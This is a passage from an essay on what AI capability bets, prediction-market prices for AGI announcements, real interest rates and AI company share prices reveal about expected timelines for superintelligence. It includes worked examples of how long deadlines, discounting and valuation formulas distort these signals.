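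Someone could reasonably take the optimistic side of every bet on AI's capabilities and the sceptical side of every bet on its economic effects. Barnett comes close to this position, with median forecasts of 2025 for exams and 2047 for transforming the world. In the discussion of Alexander's forecasts, a technical manager said some jobs that used to take a week now take a one-hour meeting and two hours of Claude's time. A state agency employee replied that nothing had changed at the agency in 18 months. Another participant pointed out that AI was writing more than 90% of code while the market for programmers had barely changed. If these accounts are typical, Grilo could easily win his unemployment bet in the same year that AI takes over AI research.

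The capability bets are more relevant to forecasting superintelligence than the economic bets, because its arrival may not depend on ordinary offices adopting AI. The economic bets test whether powerful AI will quickly change ordinary life.

### Why the record can't confirm a median

People with early dates won all three bets, but the first two came from one list of milestones and amount to a single test, so the support for early dates is weaker than it sounds. Besiroglu was on the losing side of that test and the winning side of the other. The same few people keep appearing in this record because few others bet on AI.

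These results favor an early forecaster over a late one only to the extent that the early one expected them more strongly. Suppose that in 2022 somebody with a median of 2030 for superintelligence gave two of the seven milestones a 95% chance of being met by the deadline, and somebody with a median of 2050 gave them 80%. The result should shift the odds between the two forecasters by a factor of only 1.2. Litt's bet was a better test. If the two would have given 60% and 30%, it shifts the odds by a factor of two. Together the bets shift the odds by a factor of 2.4, or less if the same advances decided both, as they probably did. A factor of 2.4 would raise an even chance that the early forecaster is right to about 70%. That is useful evidence but far from confirmation, and neither bet tested the date for superintelligence itself.

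Winning doesn't show that a bettor was confident, either. Besiroglu would have won the same $750 whether his probability was 30% or 95%.

The milestones also turned out to mean less than the bettors had expected. Barnett had trusted other people's descriptions of MATH, and Litt hadn't imagined an AI that could write some excellent papers but not others. In each case AI reached the milestone, or came close, without all the abilities the milestone was supposed to represent. Marcus and Brundage's bet may have the opposite problem. An AI could transform science and still fail their test because it can't write a great screenplay.

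The most misleading feature of these results is the order in which bets end. Someone who bets that AI will do something by a deadline can win as soon as AI does it, while someone who bets against it has to wait for the deadline. If there are 20 bets with ten-year deadlines, and each event has a 50% chance of happening by the deadline and is equally likely in any year, the optimists should have won about five bets after five years and the doubters none, although each side should end up with about ten. Early concessions make the imbalance worse, because doubters concede when they expect to lose, while optimists who expect to lose can still hope for a breakthrough. All three of the settled capability bets ended this way, between two and more than six years early.

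The crash bet doesn't have this bias, because the doubter was the one predicting the event and could have won early. But its thresholds were so low that AI companies could have had a terrible two years without falling to them.

The first bets that the optimists are likely to lose come due at the end of 2027. Brundage has to win eight tasks out of ten and Manheim needs a severe slump, so newspapers may well report in early 2028 that the predictions of fast progress have failed. That conclusion would be as poorly supported as the one drawn from the early wins. Someone whose median forecast for superintelligence is 2029 could expect both men to lose, and a ruling in Brundage's bet that AI can't write a Pulitzer-calibre novel would hardly change that date.

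## What market prices and interest rates imply about superintelligence

Only a few people have made private bets on AI, but anyone with an account can trade on a prediction market, and everyone who saves or borrows slightly affects interest rates. If many investors expected superintelligence soon, market prices and interest rates should reflect it, but they also reflect several other things, which makes them hard to interpret.

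### What a prediction-market price measures

On a prediction market, a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. A share's price in dollars is therefore the probability of a payout at which the buyer breaks even on average. Suppose people with a total of $900 give the event a 10% chance, and people with a total of $100 give it 60%. If each person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth, the price of a "yes" share will settle at 15 cents, the average of their probabilities weighted by money, even though nobody in the market thinks the chance is 15%.

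These averages can be very accurate when a question will be settled soon and a lot of money is at stake. In January 2026, several thousand people had put $6 million into a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* judged that the resulting 20% probability was probably as accurate as existing knowledge allowed. Short-lived contracts on AI attract similar sums. According to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026), traders had bet $6 million by October 28 on when Anthropic would list its shares.

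A contract on superintelligence would be harder to interpret, because of Kokotajlo's objection about the value of money afterwards. If p is again the chance of superintelligence by the deadline and v the relative value of a dollar after it, a trader who is sure of being paid should pay no more for a "yes" share than

p × v / (p × v + 1 − p).

If every trader thought superintelligence was 50% likely and v was 0.1, the price would be 9 cents, which a newspaper would report as a 9% chance.

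### Contracts on an announcement

Kalshi, a US exchange, has a contract in which "yes" wins if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the contract. The contract doesn't define intelligence, and OpenAI is also the source for verifying the outcome. Around April 2026, the prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. From 2027 on, that is about a 13% chance each year if there has been no announcement already. At the same rate, the total would reach 50% late in 2030.

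A few months earlier, Kalshi and its rival Polymarket had both put the chance of an AGI announcement during the following year at 11–15%, according to Drew's article *When Will We Reach AGI* (around December 2025). On Manifold, where people bet play money, AGI had an even chance of arriving by about 2036. That is several years later than the Kalshi prices and the Metaculus median for general AI would suggest. But a company can announce AGI well before a crowd of forecasters would agree that it exists, so the Kalshi and Manifold traders may not disagree about AI.

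OpenAI's incentives to announce AGI have also changed. Under its old agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue once it was judged to have reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that the companies removed that condition on April 27, 2026, and that the payments now run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. The change removed a financial motive for OpenAI to declare AGI and a reason for Microsoft to object, but it did not affect the models' capabilities.

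On September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch of GPT-6 Astra by welcoming people to the "AGI era". He left others to judge whether the model qualified, but said he personally thought "we're there". Holders of "yes" shares could argue that this was an announcement, and holders of "no" shares that it was an executive's opinion. Neither argument depends much on Astra's abilities, which were also in dispute. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with special software connecting it to the test, but 62.7% with the standard software.

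The contract could therefore pay out years before superintelligence arrives, or fail to pay out afterward if another company built it or OpenAI stopped using the term. Inside information makes the price a better guide to what OpenAI will say, but not to what AI will be able to do. Drew had been reporting on companies' efforts to stop employees from betting on inside information.

### The cost of waiting five years

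Long-dated contracts have a further problem, which would remain even if everybody agreed on the wording. Suppose "yes" costs 5 cents and "no" costs 95 cents, with five years to go. Someone certain that the event won't happen can buy "no" and collect $1 in five years, which is a return of

(1 / 0.95)^(1/5) − 1 = 1.0% a year.

If a savings account pays 4%, a certain dollar in five years is worth only 82 cents today. Nobody has a reason to pay more than that for a "no" share that pays a dollar then, even if it can't lose. The "yes" price of an impossible event can therefore stay as high as 18 cents.

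The next table extends this to an event with a 10% chance, assuming a 4% return elsewhere and payment at the deadline. At any "yes" price within the range in the last column, a trader who knows the true probability expects to earn more by keeping the money in the bank than by buying either side.

| Time to deadline | Highest lasting price of an impossible event | Prices at which a 10% event isn't worth trading |
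|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 cents | 10–13 cents |
| 3 years | 11 cents | 9–20 cents |
| 5 years | 18 cents | 8–26 cents |
| 10 years | 32 cents | 7–39 cents |

Prices are more likely to stay too high than too low. Enthusiasts may buy a cheap "yes" share for fun or as a long shot, and pushing the price back down means tying up a large sum for a small return. At the April price of 44 cents for an announcement before 2030, anyone who put the probability between about 35% and 51% had no reason to trade. (The upper figure is a little lower if an early announcement brings early payment.) An exchange can solve this by paying the going rate of interest on money held in contracts. Play money doesn't solve it, because traders can't use what they have staked on a question about 2036 for questions that end next week.

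### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Bond markets are far larger than any prediction market, and their prices also depend on what people expect over the next few decades. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has less reason to save, whether they expect it to go well or badly. An extra dollar will matter less later if AI makes everyone rich, and nobody will be alive to spend it if AI kills everyone. Savers would therefore demand a higher return and people would want to borrow more, so real (after-inflation) interest rates would rise.

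In its simplest form, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γ × g + δ,

where ρ is impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The remaining term, γ, is aversion to uneven consumption. It measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who consumes 10% more gets about 10% less out of an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, about 20% less. With impatience at 1% a year, the formula gives:

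| Growth | Extinction risk per year | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | None | 11% | 21% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |

Halperin still uses roughly the first of these values. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), he gives the rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. By that rule, if growth reached the 5–10% or more that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei talk about, real rates would be near 10%.

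Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30–50 years or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), also treats market prices as a way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

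The argument is stronger against near-certainty than against moderate probabilities. Suppose investors expect three more years of ordinary 2% growth, and after that either more of the same or a permanent jump to 10%. With γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the yields on bonds that pay everything at the end would be:

| Chance of the jump | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
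| 20% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 8.6% | 10.2% |

A 50% chance of the jump has much less than half the effect of a certain jump. A bond is worth most to people in the future where they stay relatively poor, so that future determines most of its price. Over 30 years, this shrinks the effect so much that a 20% chance of explosive growth adds only about 0.6 points to the yield, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy. The risk of extinction also raises yields more on shorter bonds. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years adds 2.2 points to the ten-year yield, but the same chance spread over 30 years adds only 0.7 points to the 30-year yield.

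### What bond yields have done

The best measure of real rates is the yield on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Roytburg reports that real rates rose three to four percentage points between 2021 and September 2026. The ten-year TIPS yield was around −1% for much of 2021, so that rise would put it at about 2–3%. This is close to what the formula gives for ordinary growth, at least when γ is 1. Halperin attributes part of the rise to the largest technology companies' spending on data centres and equipment, which had reached about 2% of GDP a year. Borrowing to build data centres raises rates now, whether or not anybody expects superintelligence.

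Using yields to forecast AI requires evidence that they rise with growth. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues compared medium-term real rates across countries and found that they were higher where people expected faster growth and where growth later turned out faster. This supports a link between rates and growth within the range that countries have experienced, but nobody has data on an economy growing at 30% a year.

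*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) offers a more direct test, using US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Surprisingly, long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Most of the fall began in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside experts had already tried some of the models.

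To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year. Using a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, a pattern this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With a 30-day window, the figure was 13%. The result is suggestive but far from certain.

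They then split the releases by whether the Metaculus median forecast for general AI moved earlier or later around that date. Yields clearly fell around the 17 releases after which the median moved earlier, but not around the other 13. The simple version of the interest-rate argument predicts that yields should rise, because news of faster AI progress should make investors expect faster growth or greater danger.

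Halperin told Roytburg that the falls would suggest investors had on average been disappointed. That fits the overall average but not the split, unless bond investors had been hoping for much more than Metaculus forecasters had. The falls are also implausibly large for this explanation. In a standard model with γ at 2, each release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the cut in growth adds up to about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Yet in a survey that Halperin helped to run, most respondents, including AI researchers, expected AI to add only about half a point.

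Andrews and Farboodi discuss other reasons yields can fall while expected growth rises. AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people, who save more of their income and invest the savings in safe bonds. Households that own few shares may expect AI to make them poorer. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, making government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. But the data do rule out a changing risk of extinction as the whole explanation, because that would affect ordinary and inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity equally, and the ratio of their prices moved too.

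Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but rose after releases of open ones, which anybody can download. AI progress as a whole may therefore have had a smaller effect on yields than the closed releases suggest. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample leaves out Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open, although adding those two companies gave similar results. Both studies end well before November 2026, when forecasters moved their dates, so neither shows whether bond investors reacted to METR's report.

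### Replies to the interest-rate argument

Even somebody who expects rapid growth may want to save, for a reason the formula leaves out. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the incentive to save depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the goods people already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if it brings things that no money can buy today, such as a treatment for an incurable disease, a dollar may be worth more in ten years than now, and people should save for them.

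It also leaves out uncertainty. If investors expect faster growth but can't tell how fast, or who will benefit, they may save as a precaution. In a common version of the model, this lowers the real rate by ½ × γ² × σ², where σ is the standard deviation of growth. With σ at 10 percentage points, the reduction is half a percentage point if γ is 1 and two points if γ is 2. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in this kind of uncertainty explained little of what happened around the releases. But their calculation uses average consumption, which doesn't reflect the extra reason to save of someone who fears losing a job to AI, as Adam Gleave does.

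Investors may also be uninformed. Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and there is little reason to think pension funds did better. The usual answer is that better-informed investors would correct the price because they could profit from doing so. In the bond market, they would borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back once yields had risen. If the 30-year real yield rose from 3% to 5%, a bond that pays everything at the end would lose about 44% of its value, and someone who had bet against it could spend the profit before superintelligence arrived.

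This trade avoids Kokotajlo's objection only if other investors change their minds in time. If they keep expecting ordinary growth until a few weeks before superintelligence, the informed investor will have paid to borrow bonds for years and will have little time to enjoy the gain. People who now expect superintelligence soon probably have too little money to move the price themselves. If 1% of investors' money belonged to people certain of the jump in the last table, and the rest to people certain it wouldn't happen, the ten-year yield would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points.

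Today's yields are good evidence that the investors who hold most of the money don't expect explosive growth or extinction within a few years, but much weaker evidence that those investors are right. Someone who trusts METR's measurements more than a pension fund's opinion of AI needn't change their median forecast much in response to real rates of 2–3%.

### AI shares as a bet

Buying shares in AI companies is easier than betting against bonds, and in some ways better than a personal bet. The buyer doesn't have to find an opponent, agree on a definition of superintelligence or appoint a judge. They can also sell whenever they like, so someone who expects money to lose its value after superintelligence arrives can take any profit before then.

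OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious companies to buy, were both private in September 2026, so most people could bet on them only through suppliers and investors such as Nvidia, CoreWeave and SoftBank. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic then planned to start trading on November 19, at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

The drawback is that a share price depends on profits as well as dates. Suppose a company's shares will rise tenfold if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and the company keeps most of the gains, and will otherwise keep their present value. One investor gives superintelligence a 50% chance by then, but thinks competition leaves only a 20% chance that this company would keep the gains. Another gives superintelligence a 10% chance and is sure the company would keep them. Both put the chance of the tenfold rise at 10%, so they would pay the same price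 even though they disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is by 2030. Halperin thinks competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple.

Higher interest rates work against the shares too. A standard formula for the value of a share is

price = next year's dividend / (required return − dividend growth).

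A share with a $4 dividend, a required return of 8% and dividend growth of 4% is worth $100. If AI raises the required return to 13%, the share is still worth $100 with dividend growth of 9%, but $67 with growth of 7% and $200 with growth of 11%. Good news about AI can therefore lower the share price of an AI company whose profits don't grow quickly enough.

Nvidia's share price has given little indication of when investors expect superintelligence. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern in it around the 30 releases, even those after which forecasters expected AI sooner. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. An analyst who spoke to Roytburg thought traders were selling Nvidia, already enormous, to buy companies that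 depended more heavily on OpenAI. Such traders were betting on which company would profit from the new model, and one whose median forecast was 2028 could have made the same trade as one whose median was 2050.
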